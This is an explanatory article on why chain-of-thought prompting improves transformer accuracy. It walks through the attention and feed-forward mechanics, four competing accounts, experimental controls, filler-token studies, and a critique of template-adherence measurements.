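# How chain-of-thought prompting changes what happens inside a transformer

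## What chain-of-thought prompting is, and the accounts of why it works

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the prompt is the text it starts from. A CoT prompt contains either a few solved examples, called exemplars, or a short instruction to work in steps. CoT prompting doesn't change the model's weights. It often sharply raises accuracy on multi-step arithmetic and symbolic problems, and researchers disagree about why.

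Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022 in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Earlier groups had trained models to produce intermediate steps. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes a similar method, the "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues, which held intermediate computations, mainly for programs. Wei's group needed eight handwritten exemplars and no training. A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) found in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the exemplars were unnecessary too. Adding "Let's think step by step" after the question produced much of the gain.

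### One problem under three prompts

One of Wei and colleagues' exemplars works well as a test question. Jason has 20 lollipops, gives some to Denny and has 12 left. How many did Denny get?

| Prompt | What the model sees besides the question | A typical continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | A solved problem with its result only: 3 cars are parked, 2 more arrive, the answer is 5 | The answer is 8. |
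| Few-shot CoT | The same solved problem with its working: 3 cars at first, 2 more arrive, 3 + 2 = 5, the answer is 5 | Jason began with 20. Now he has 12. So he gave away 20 − 12 = 8. The answer is 8. |
| Zero-shot CoT | No solved problem; the instruction to think step by step follows the question | Jason had 20 lollipops and kept 12. The difference is 20 − 12 = 8, so Denny got 8. |

The first row is a direct-answer run, and the other two are step-by-step runs. The written steps are the text between the question and the final answer. In Kojima and colleagues' version, the model first writes its steps. The experimenters then append a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model completes it in a second pass.

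The same group's results on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, help separate the effect of exemplars from the effect of steps. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 solved 10.4% of the problems when asked directly with no exemplars and 15.6% with eight exemplars that gave only answers, so exemplars without working did little for this model. It solved 40.7% with the step-by-step instruction alone and 48.7% with eight exemplars that included working.

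The lollipop problem is a poor example of the gain because it takes only one subtraction. Wei and colleagues found very small or negative gains on one-operation problems, while on GSM8K the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models they tested more than doubled. In Kojima and colleagues' tests, accuracy on a set of commonsense questions fell from 68.8% to 64.6% with the prompt. An explanation of the mechanism has to account for the small and negative effects as well as the large gains.

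### The path of one token through the model

The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, in which each token position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. Suppose a model working step by step has written "20 − 12 =" and is about to generate the next token.

A lookup table, the embedding matrix, turns the "=" into a vector $h^0$, typically of some thousands of numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream. The model keeps one such vector for each token position, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update at layer $l$ as

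$$h^l = h^{l-1} + a^l + f^l,$$

where $a^l$ comes from the layer's attention heads and $f^l$ from its feed-forward part. (The formula leaves out normalisation and position information, which matter little here.)

An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. It computes a query vector $q$ from the current position and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ from each position $j$ up to and including the current one, then returns

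$$\sum_j \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) v_j .$$

The softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and $d_k$ is the number of dimensions in each key vector. At the "=", one head might put most of its weight on "20" and another on "12", and both numbers would then be in the residual stream at that position.

The feed-forward part works on each position separately:

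$$f = W_{\text{down}} \cdot \mathrm{Act}(W_{\text{up}} \cdot x).$$

Here $x$ is the residual-stream vector after attention, $W_{\text{up}}$ maps it to a much longer vector, and Act is a nonlinear function that the layer applies to each entry. Each entry of $\mathrm{Act}(W_{\text{up}} \cdot x)$ is one neuron. Each neuron has a column in $W_{\text{down}}$, which is a fixed direction that the neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. Many current models, including Llama and Gemma, also use a second "gate" matrix, but their neurons are still entries in a long intermediate vector.

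After the last layer a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the residual-stream vector into one score (a logit) for every token $i$ in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Most of the experiments use greedy decoding, in which the program running the model appends the most probable token to the text. If that token is "8", the "8" gets its own embedding and residual stream.

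An attention head in layer 5 reads only the output of layer 4 at the current and earlier positions. If the model computes a result in layer 30, no head in layer 5 can read it from there, even at later positions. The result can reach the early layers only if the model writes it as a token and then takes that token as input. A model that answers directly can't do this before it has to give the answer.

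The two kinds of run therefore differ in both their prompts and their generated text. Attention heads can attend to the exemplars or the instruction in the prompt at every later step. An experiment that compares activations in the two runs picks up both differences unless its design separates them.

### The accounts and what each predicts

One account locates the change in the output probabilities, another in the form of the text, and a third in the neurons. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements for all three. A fourth account, the main rival to these, is about what the written steps do after the model generates them.

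On the narrowing account, CoT prompting reduces the likely next tokens to the correct one and a few others. If so, entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is, should be lower with CoT than without it at comparable points in the two runs, especially where the final answer begins. But narrowing can explain accuracy only if probability moves towards the *correct* token. Sharpening a distribution without reordering it leaves the same token most likely, so under greedy decoding the answer would not change. It would also count against the account if entropy fell just as far on questions that the model went on to get wrong. Even when the answer is right, low entropy may come too late to explain it. Once the run contains "20 − 12 = 8", the token after "The answer is" is close to certain because the model can copy it, so low entropy there results from having found the answer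 and doesn't explain how the model found it.

The template account holds that chain-of-thought prompting helps because the model reproduces the form of the solutions in the exemplars. These solutions tend to state the given quantities, apply an operation, produce a new quantity and close with an answer phrase. If the account is right, accuracy should track how closely the output keeps to that form. Exemplars with faulty logic but the right form should help nearly as much as sound ones, and exemplars from a different kind of task should help less. The last two predictions have some support. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of work on these mechanisms by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), cites several studies in which models reached correct answers from exemplars with invalid reasoning, provided the structure was coherent. Kojima and colleagues saw performance drop when the exemplars' question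 type did not match the task's.

The step-by-step instruction is evidence against the template account, because it raised GSM8K accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7% without giving the model a worked solution to imitate. A defender can reply that the model learned the form of a worked solution during training and that the instruction only prompts the model to use it. That may well be right, but it makes the account harder to refute. A fair test has to hold the form fixed and vary something else.

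According to the neuron account, a CoT prompt improves the answer by changing which feed-forward neurons are active, or how many. Any change in the input text changes some activations, so the account becomes testable only when it specifies particular neurons, or a direction of change, and ties them to the result. Disabling those neurons should then remove the gain, and activating them in a direct-answer run should recover part of it. It would count against the account if the difference in activation vanished once both runs processed the same words, or if disabling the neurons did not reduce accuracy.

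On the computation-and-memory account, the model uses the written steps to compute its answer. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much sequential computation it can do for any one token. Writing out steps gets around this limit by spreading the computation over many tokens, and attention heads at later tokens can read each written result. Gains should then grow with the number of steps that depend on one another, which agrees with the contrast between one-operation problems and GSM8K. The account also predicts that if an experimenter changes the written "20 − 12 = 8" to "20 − 12 = 9" and lets the model finish, it should answer 9. If it still answers 8, it is getting the answer some other way, perhaps directly from the question.

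In the original paper, Wei and colleagues tried to separate the effects of computation and memory, using two large Google models, LaMDA 137B and PaLM 540B. In one variant, the exemplars replaced the reasoning steps with a row of dots, one for each character of the equation that the problem needed. This gave the models extra but empty tokens, and accuracy stayed about the same as for direct answers. In another variant, the exemplars gave the reasoning after the answer, so the model could not use it to produce the answer. Accuracy was again about the same as for direct answers. A third variant asked for only the equation before the answer, which helped on problems of one or two steps but did little on GSM8K.

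The reversed order is particularly awkward for the template account. Even if the template includes the order of the parts, we still have to explain why the order matters so much, and the obvious explanation is that the answer draws on the steps before it.

The result with the dots is weaker evidence about extra computation in general. Pan and colleagues report later experiments in which extra tokens did help. Pfau and colleagues got transformers to solve hard problems after producing only filler tokens, and Goyal and colleagues improved performance with a special "pause" token. In both cases, the researchers trained the models to use these tokens. The most likely explanation is that a transformer can learn to compute over meaningless tokens, but that the models of 2022 had never learned to do so from ordinary text.

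All four accounts can be true together. In the lollipop run, the exemplars may set the form of the sentences, attention heads may retrieve 20 and 12 from the text, neurons may raise the scores of number tokens, and the written 8 may then leave little doubt about the token after "The answer is". Researchers still disagree about which of these steps explains the gain, meaning which one would return accuracy to the direct-answer level if it alone were disrupted.

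### Observing a correlate and intervening

Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA 137B's correct GSM8K solutions and found the written steps sound in all but two. The memory account predicts this, but so does the possibility that a model which can already get the answer is also good at writing a plausible justification for it. Reading more solutions would not distinguish the two explanations, because both predict that correct answers will tend to come with sound steps. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change one thing, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the answer changes. The experiment with reversed exemplars did this to the prompt, and researchers can also do it inside the network.

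Probing is an observational method. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a piece of information from a model's internal activations, such as how many lollipops Jason has at a given point in the text. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but as Rai and colleagues stress, this is not evidence that the model uses it.

Ablation tests whether a component is necessary by removing or corrupting it and seeing what the model can no longer do. Experimenters may set the component's output to zero, add noise to it, replace it with its average over many inputs, or swap in its value from a different input. Zeros and noise can put the network into a state that never occurred in training, and accuracy may fall for that reason alone. A null result is also ambiguous, because if two heads do the same job, removing either one may change nothing.

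Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run into another and measures how the output changes. Suppose the model answers the lollipop question once with 20 lollipops and once with 30. If copying a single head's output from the 20-lollipop run into the 30-lollipop run moves the answer from 18 towards 8, that output is at least partly *sufficient* to produce the difference. Rai and colleagues recommend measuring the shift as the difference between the two answers' logits, since some components raise the scores of both answers and measuring only one score would overstate their role in choosing between them. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) describes applying the method to CoT prompting by copying the outputs of attention heads from a step-by-step run into a direct-answer run.

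Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations during generation. If this made a model write out steps when prompted for a direct answer, the direction would play a causal role in starting that behaviour, but it might not affect whether the sums are right.

Much of the published work on CoT prompting is observational. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their own measurements are, and Pan and colleagues put causal tests in realistic settings first on their list of what the field needs. They also note that many of the cleaner results come from toy models trained on synthetic data.

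### From a prompt to a trained habit

In 2022, chain-of-thought prompting improved results only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues observed that smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. Smaller models can now benefit too. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among 29 open models of at most 35 billion parameters, the one-third that benefited most gained about 69 percentage points on GSM8K. The change has been convenient for research on mechanisms, because probing, ablation, patching and steering all require access to a model's activations, and most such studies use open models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

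Meanwhile, developers began training models to do what the prompt had made them do. *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 transformed the industry* traces this development from Kojima and colleagues' sentence to reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for correct output and learns to work through a problem first. By late 2026, the leading models write out steps without being asked, and users of some models can't turn this off. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests that set its reasoning effort to "none", and Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5.2 describes thinking as always on.

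Even models with no reasoning mode, or with it turned off, now sometimes write out their reasoning. When Ariel and colleagues told 29 open models not to show any working, a third of the replies still ran past 16 tokens. These longer replies often contained reasoning, so asking for a direct answer no longer guarantees one without written reasoning.

Most of the evidence on mechanisms comes from ordinary models given a CoT prompt, and it may not apply to models trained to reason with reinforcement learning. That training changes the model's weights, which a prompt cannot do, and the resulting model may use its written steps differently.

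## Setting up a fair comparison between step-by-step and direct answers

Yang and colleagues' July 2025 study measured text, probabilities and neurons with the same pairs of prompts, so a flaw in the prompts would affect all three sets of results. The group tested six open models of 2 to 70 billion parameters: Gemma2 at 2B, 9B and 27B, LLaMA3.2-3B, and LLaMA3.1 at 8B and 70B. Of the nine datasets, three contain mathematics word problems, four need general knowledge and two are symbolic puzzles. Each prompt had four exemplars. The models used greedy decoding and could write up to 300 tokens, and a script then picked out the final answer. For LLaMA3.1-8B, Yang and colleagues list accuracies on six of the datasets:

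| Dataset | Form of the answer | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | number | 17.7% | 77.7% |
| Date | date | 44.2% | 71.0% |
| Last Letters | string of letters | 0.0% | 45.0% |
| AQuA | one of five options | 31.1% | 49.6% |
| Sports | yes or no | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Coin Flip | yes or no | 45.8% | 100.0% |

In Coin Flip, the model has to say whether a coin is still heads up after some people have flipped it and others have not. Without steps it was right 45.8% of the time, and guessing would be right about half the time, so there is no sign that it can do the task directly. In Last Letters, it has to join the last letters of four words, and it never succeeded directly. If we compare activations over all the questions in these datasets, the direct answers are mostly wrong and many more of the step-by-step answers are right, so any difference may come from correctness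 rather than from working in steps. Keeping only the questions that both runs answer correctly would control for this, but Last Letters has none, and on GSM8K they make up at most 17.7% of the test set and are probably the easier ones.

### One problem, two runs

The lollipop problem is one of the four exemplars in Yang and colleagues' prompts for SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic word problems. Anyone who wants to use it as the test question has to take it out of the exemplars first. The exemplar about Olivia's bagels has to go too, because its answer is also 8 and the model could copy it. That leaves the parked cars (answer 5) and Shawn's toys (answer 9). With only the first of these written out, and in slightly different words, the two runs look like this:

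| | Direct-answer run | Step-by-step run |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplar question | A car park has 3 cars and 2 more arrive. How many is that? | The same |
| Exemplar answer | The answer is 5. | At first there are 3 cars. Then 2 arrive, and 3 + 2 = 5. So the answer is 5. |
| Test question | Jason had 20 lollipops, gave Denny some and has 12 left. How many did Denny get? | The same |
| Text the model writes | The answer is 8. | Jason had 20 and now has 12. 20 − 12 = 8. So the answer is 8. |

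An experimenter can compare the two runs at some positions and not at others:

| Position | Fair to compare? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the test question | Yes | The model has written nothing yet, so any difference comes from the exemplars. |
| First written token ("The" or "Jason") | No | The tokens differ, and they begin different kinds of sentence. |
| The "=" in "20 − 12 =" | No | The direct-answer run has no such position. A second step-by-step run with other numbers would be a better partner. |
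| The "is" before the final answer | Yes, with care | The token is the same and the answer comes next, but only one run already contains "= 8". |
| The final "8" | No, if the question is how the model chose it | The choice happened one position earlier. |
| Average over all the written text | No | One average covers a short stock phrase, and the other covers names, sums and the stock phrase. |

At the "is" in "The answer is", the step-by-step and direct-answer runs differ both in their exemplars and in whether the context contains the steps. Two extra runs can separate these effects. In one, the experimenter keeps the chain-of-thought exemplars but puts "The answer is" straight after the question, so the model can't write steps first. In the other, the experimenter keeps the direct-answer exemplars and pastes in the steps from the step-by-step run. If the pasted steps raise accuracy to the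 full step-by-step level, the exemplars matter only because they get the model to write the steps. A drawback of pasting is that the model might never have written those steps under the direct-answer prompt.

### Differences that can pass for an explanation

In Yang and colleagues' prompts, the step-by-step exemplars end with "So the answer is" and the direct ones with "The answer is". This difference matters because the group measured the probabilities of the words in this phrase. The word "answer" may be easier to predict after "So the" at the end of a solution than after "The" at the start of a reply. A rise in its probability caused by the wording would then look like narrowing. Using the same phrase in both prompts removes the problem.

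The kind of token matters most for the neuron account. If digits activate fewer neurons than ordinary words, a run full of sums would have a lower average count of active neurons than a run consisting of "The answer is 8", even if the prompt didn't change how the model processed any given token. Measuring at the same word in the same phrase in both runs avoids this problem.

A component that is more active during written steps may also be responding to their layout (short sentences, "first", "then" and a closing phrase) rather than calculating. The control is text laid out as steps but containing no calculation, such as "First, consider Jason. Then consider Denny. This leads to the result." If the component is just as active there, its activity has to do with format. The same text tests the template account, which predicts that accuracy should hold up as long as the form is kept.

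Low entropy just before the final answer may only reflect the model copying the 8 from its written steps, as described in the previous section. To test this, an experimenter can replace the steps with ones from another question that have about the same length, layout and kinds of token, but end in, for example, 30 − 21 = 9. If the model then answers 9 with equal confidence, low entropy is weak evidence that it has solved the lollipop problem.

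Experiments that copy activations from one run into another need two more controls, because inserting any outside vector can disturb the output. Copying in random activations of similar size shows how much of the effect is disturbance. Copying from a step-by-step run on an unrelated question shows how much comes from having steps of any kind. Only the part of the effect that neither control reproduces can come from information about the problem itself.

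The remaining difference is length. A step-by-step run has more tokens between the question and the answer, and the model does some computation at each one. Researchers have tested this difference more than the others, usually with filler tokens such as dots, a count from 1 to 100, or other text unrelated to the problem.

### What the 2022 ablations measured

Wei and colleagues made the first attempt, alongside the two other variants of their prompt that the previous section described. They published full figures only for LaMDA 137B, averaged over five orderings of the exemplars:

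| What the model writes | GSM8K | SVAMP | MAWPS | Last letters | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 29.5% | 43.2% | 5.8% | 49.0% |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4% | 35.1% | 50.1% | not tested | not tested |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4% | 28.0% | 41.3% | 7.2% | 50.7% |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1% | 30.7% | 43.6% | 0.0% | 50.2% |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3% | 36.7% | 57.9% | 77.5% | 99.6% |

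LaMDA gained less than 8 points from CoT prompting on GSM8K, so the two symbolic tasks give a much clearer contrast. On the last-letters task, here with two words instead of four, accuracy was 77.5% when the steps came before the answer and zero when the same kind of steps came after it.

On SVAMP, writing only an equation did nearly as well as writing full steps. On GSM8K, it did slightly worse than writing no steps at all, and Wei and colleagues concluded that those questions are too hard to turn straight into an equation. One of their examples suggests that evaluating the equation is also difficult. Mike scores 4 points in his first 20 minutes of ping pong and 25% more in the next 20, which makes 9 in total. The model wrote (4 + 20 * 0.25) = 6. The equation is wrong because it takes a quarter of the minutes instead of the points. It happens to equal 9, but the model evaluated it incorrectly.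 So a model that writes only an equation has to translate the whole problem at once and evaluate a long expression without intermediate results, both of which are hard.

The dots were a weak control for length. A row of dots as long as the equation is shorter than the full steps would be, and tokenizers often merge several dots into one token. The model also had to write the dots itself.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a better design, which replaces the written steps with copies of "...". The filler starts at zero tokens and grows by five at a time until it is as long as the longest chain sampled for that question. Across this test and a similar one, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did equally well with and without filler, as Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) report in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*.

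Some later work replaces the entire chain with a single "...". *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) does this because of evidence that repeated filler gives less reliable measurements. A single "..." can show whether the answer changes when the steps are removed, but unlike repeated filler, it doesn't control for length.

### Dots that a small model learned to use

Pfau and colleagues wanted to know whether the null results reflected a limit of transformers or a lack of suitable training. They trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters on a puzzle called 3SUM. The input is a list of items $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each a short row of digits, and the model has to say whether any three different items add up to zero in every digit, ignoring tens:

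$$x_i + x_j + x_k \equiv \mathbf{0} \pmod{10}.$$

For the list 01, 10, 73, 27 the answer is yes, because 10, 73 and 27 give 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. The number of triples grows with the cube of the list's length, while one attention layer can relate only pairs of positions. With dots, the model can get around this limit by adding one pair of items at each dot and, in the next layer, looking for a third item that completes the sum. At the answer position, it then only needs to check whether it found such an item at any dot.

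On lists of twelve items, models with filler dots between question and answer reached 100% accuracy, while models without them reached 66%, close to chance, despite training for five times as many epochs. On an easier puzzle about pairs, accuracy was 78.7% without filler or written steps, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with written steps.

To teach the model to use the dots, Pfau and colleagues had to mix the dot sequences with written solutions in which each step could be worked out independently. When later steps depended on earlier ones, as in most human reasoning, the model failed to learn to use the dots in eight of nine runs. Training on dots alone also failed. Ordinary text contains few solutions with independent steps, which may be why the models of 2022 and 2023 did not benefit from filler.

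Filler tokens add parallel computation, but they don't allow a longer sequence of dependent operations. A dot is the same whatever the model has computed at that position, so it can't carry a result back to the early layers as a written step can. Pfau and colleagues make the same point in terms of complexity theory. With a polynomial number of filler tokens, a transformer remains within TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, while long enough written steps can take it beyond that class. Pan and colleagues overstate what filler can do when they take the filler results to mean that extra tokens provide computational depth whatever their content. A null result with filler therefore counts only against the version of the computation account in which more parallel work would have been enough.

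### Filler tokens in recent models

Models released since then often do benefit from filler, and without special training. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports tests of open models, including Llama and Qwen models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and ARC. Adding spaces, line breaks, full stops and similar characters raised accuracy by up to 12.4 percentage points, and smaller models tended to gain more. More than 64 padding tokens severely hurt performance in every model but one, so filler isn't neutral, and experimenters can't add as much as they like.

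The most detailed evidence comes from Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*. They tested two very large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, with filler between the question and the answer in both the exemplars and the test question. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. When DeepSeek had to recall a fact and add a number to it ("What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?"), accuracy rose from 54% to about 72%. With two facts to recall and add, it rose only from 21% to 24%.

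Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, but on the one-fact task scrambled sequences levelled off about 10 points lower. Filler placed before the question gave no gain, so a longer prompt alone was evidently not enough. The model's computation at those tokens can't depend on the question, because the question comes later.

Brauer and colleagues then tested whether the filler positions held anything specific to the question. They took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the stored keys and values at 100 dots from the first question's run into the second's. In the second run, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to about 11th place among the candidate next tokens, and in 13% of pairs the model gave it as its answer. The dots were identical in both runs, so the change must have come from what the model had computed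 there.

Computation over filler tokens doesn't look like written reasoning. Brauer and colleagues tracked the intermediate values in the equation problems under three conditions, using the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to an intermediate layer to see which token it favours. With no filler, the values appeared one after another through the layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same order through the layers, but spread across the dots. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The comparison covers one task in one model, and Brauer and colleagues call it a visual comparison, not proof of two different algorithms. The results fit the view that filler gives a model more room to do the computation it already does in a single pass.

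Filler doesn't help every model. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 models ten exemplars and used the numbers 1 to 100 as filler. On nested arithmetic, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash gained between 9 and 11 points, while all seven open models changed by less than 3 points. Gains were more widespread on four-digit multiplication, with 10 points for Opus 4.5, 7 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 6 for Llama 4 Maverick, but none for Qwen3-235B. The largest gain, 30 points on arithmetic for Claude Opus 4.6, is hard to interpret because the model's interface doesn't let experimenters write the beginning of its reply, and the researchers warn that selection effects may have distorted the result.

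Baherwani and colleagues describe the gain from filler, where there is one, as small compared with the gain from written steps on the same problems. In recent models, length can account for part of the advantage of step-by-step answers, but not most of it on these tasks.

A gain from filler also doesn't always come from work on the question. Baherwani and colleagues tested Qwen3-235B on multiplication without exemplars and blocked attention from the filler to everything before it, so that the model couldn't use the question at those positions. The gain remained. They suggest that the filler may have changed how attention was distributed or moved the answer to a later position. A study that uses filler to control for length therefore needs a control for the filler too. One option is to move the filler in front of the question, which is easy and works on closed models but changes the distance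 between question and answer. Another is to block attention, which keeps every token in place but requires access to the model's internals.

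## Measuring how closely the output follows an answer template

If the template account is right, accuracy should rise as the output follows the form of the exemplars more closely. Yang and colleagues tested this using only the generated text. They counted how many words in the output also occur in the exemplars or the question. Then they scored whole outputs for structure and compared the scores with accuracy.

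### Where the words come from

The word count uses four classes of keyword:

| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Time | then, after, first, finally, so, because, therefore |
| Action | +, −, =, add, divide, increase |
| Location and people | there, someone, he, their |
| Number | any number |

The group built the list by running a part-of-speech tagger over the prompts and questions of all the datasets and sorting the candidates by hand. The time class also includes words that mark a logical connection, such as "because" and "therefore".

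Suppose the exemplar for the lollipop problem is the one about parked cars ("Then 2 arrive, and 3 + 2 = 5. So the answer is 5.") and the model writes "Jason had 20 and now has 12. 20 − 12 = 8. So the answer is 8." The "so" and the "=" appear in the exemplar, and 20 and 12 appear in the question, but the minus sign and the 8 appear in neither.

In Gemma2-27B's outputs, time and action words matched the exemplars more often, and numbers matched the question more often, especially on the three mathematics datasets and on Date. Overlap with the question was low on the general-knowledge datasets Bamboogle, StrategyQA and Sports, whose questions don't contain the facts the model needs. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model takes the structure of its answer from the exemplars and the content from the question.

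However, almost any correct solution would show the same pattern. Word problems rarely contain "=" or "therefore", so those words can hardly match the question, and a model that took its numbers from the exemplars would get the answer wrong. A useful control would compare the exemplars with solutions the model wrote without seeing them, when told only to think step by step. If "so" and "=" matched just as often, the overlap would not be evidence of imitation.

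Exchanging prompts between datasets is a better test because it changes the exemplars but not the questions. Yang, Zhao and Li (2024) used exemplars from one dataset with questions from another in *Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study with 50 questions per dataset. Numbers still mostly matched the question, and time words still mostly matched the borrowed exemplars. But this result isn't very informative either, because nearly all the exemplars contain "so". A rarer word would be more informative. For example, "originally" occurs in three of the four GSM8K exemplars and none of the four Date exemplars, so if it appeared in solutions only under the GSM8K exemplars, the model would clearly be copying it.

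### Scoring the structure by hand

For the second measurement, Yang and colleagues describe the typical worked solution with a formula:

$$\mathcal{E}_p \xrightarrow{\;\mathcal{O}\;} \mathcal{E}_g + \mathcal{S}_l .$$

$\mathcal{E}_p$ stands for the given entities (20 and 12 in the lollipop problem), $\mathcal{O}$ for an operation (subtraction), $\mathcal{E}_g$ for a new entity that the operation produces (8), and $\mathcal{S}_l$ for the closing answer statement ("So the answer is 8.").

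The scoring procedure has three parts:

1. Extract the entities from the input. For arithmetic these are the numbers.
2. Check that the output contains an entity that wasn't in the input.
3. Check that the output ends with the phrase "the answer is" and an answer.

An output that passes the checks counts as adherent, and a prompt's score is its number of adherent outputs. Coin Flip and Last Letters solutions don't reliably produce new entities, so for those tasks the second check counts the words "flips", "is", "was", "are", "be" and "were" and requires more than four. Almost any few sentences of English will pass this check. One of the Coin Flip exemplars contains six of these words.

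Here is how four possible answers to the lollipop problem do under the arithmetic version:

| Output | New number? | Closing phrase? | Adherent? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jason had 20 and now has 12. 20 − 12 = 8. So the answer is 8. | Yes, 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The answer is 8. | Only in the answer itself | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Jason had 20 and got 12 more. 20 + 12 = 32. So the answer is 32. | Yes, 32 | Yes | Yes | No |
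| 20 − 12 = 8, so Denny got 8 lollipops. | Yes, 8 | No | No | Yes |

It is unclear whether a direct answer such as "The answer is 8." fits the template. The formula lists the new entity and the answer statement separately, which suggests that this output should fail. But the described procedure requires only a number that wasn't in the input, and the 8 meets that requirement. If the script counts the 8, the score doesn't distinguish step-by-step outputs from direct ones. If the script ignores it, the score partly measures whether the model wrote any steps, and it is already widely agreed that writing steps raises accuracy on GSM8K.

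The formula includes the operation, but no check tests for it or requires the output to use the numbers in the question. The third row therefore gets full marks for the wrong sum.

Adherence and accuracy can also fall together because the script that extracted the final answers found none, whatever the quality of the reasoning. If the script relied on the closing phrase "the answer is", it would have marked the output in the last row wrong despite the correct subtraction. An output that ran into the 300-token limit would also lack the phrase and probably an answer.

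### The correlation on GSM8K

Yang and colleagues gave the models GSM8K questions with the dataset's own exemplars and with several sets from other datasets. For each model, they plotted the number of adherent outputs against accuracy, with one point per set of exemplars. The correlation $r$ ranged from 0.75 to 0.92 across five models and was statistically significant in four. They also report $R^2$, from 0.57 to 0.84, which is the square of $r$.

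These are high correlations from very few points. The usual test for a correlation over $n$ points is

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

with $n-2$ degrees of freedom. For $r = 0.75$, the two-sided p-value is 0.03 with eight points, 0.052 with seven and 0.086 with six. If every model had the same number of points, the non-significant result must be the lowest correlation, so each plot has at most seven points (assuming the usual 5% threshold). Yang and colleagues print eight sets of step-by-step exemplars, so at least one set seems to be missing from the comparison.

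With seven data points, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.75 runs from about zero to 0.96, and for 0.92 it runs from 0.54 to 0.99. The five models also received the same questions and the same sets of exemplars, and exemplars that confuse one model will probably confuse the others, so their results aren't five independent replications.

A single bad prompt can also produce a correlation this high. Suppose six prompts give adherence between 90% and 94% and accuracy between 70% and 74%, with no correlation among the six. If a seventh gives 20% adherence and 10% accuracy, the correlation over all seven is 0.99. Something similar may have happened here, because Yang and colleagues report that the Sports exemplars in particular gave low adherence and poor accuracy on GSM8K. Those exemplars ask whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible, contain no arithmetic and end in "yes"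 or "no". They differ from the GSM8K exemplars in subject and type of answer as well as in structure, and any of these differences could lower accuracy on problems that need a numerical answer.

Yang and colleagues have explained the correlation in two opposite ways. In the 2024 version, they suggested that a model has to understand the exemplars to imitate them, and that the same understanding makes its answers more accurate. By 2025, they regarded the structure itself as the key factor, more important than the logical correctness of the steps. We would expect the correlation under either explanation.

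### Changing the exemplars on purpose

Several groups had already run more informative tests, damaging one property of the exemplars at a time and measuring how much accuracy fell. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, did this mainly with Google's PaLM-62B. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, used text-davinci-002 and a sample of 800 GSM8K questions. The table below gives their GSM8K results, with the last column showing the share of the gain over direct answering that remains after each change.

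| Model | Exemplars | Accuracy | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-62B | Answers only | 10.1% | – |
| PaLM-62B | Ordinary steps | 27.4% | 100% |
| PaLM-62B | Greek letters for numbers | 25.7% | 90% |
| PaLM-62B | Wrong equations, such as 5 + 3 = 7 | 24.4% | 83% |
| PaLM-62B | Words without equations | 21.5% | 66% |
| PaLM-62B | Steps about other people and objects | 16.6% | 38% |
| PaLM-62B | Equations without words | 10.0% | none |
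| text-davinci-002 | Answers only | 15.4% | – |
| text-davinci-002 | Ordinary steps | 48.5% | 100% |
| text-davinci-002 | Invalid reasoning | 39.5% | 73% |
| text-davinci-002 | Numbers and wording out of order | 23.1% | 23% |
| text-davinci-002 | Numbers and wording unrelated to the question | 11.0% | none |

Replacing the numbers in the prompt's examples with Greek letters, so that Shawn starts with α toys, barely changed PaLM's performance, and neither did making the sums wrong. These results seem to support the template account.

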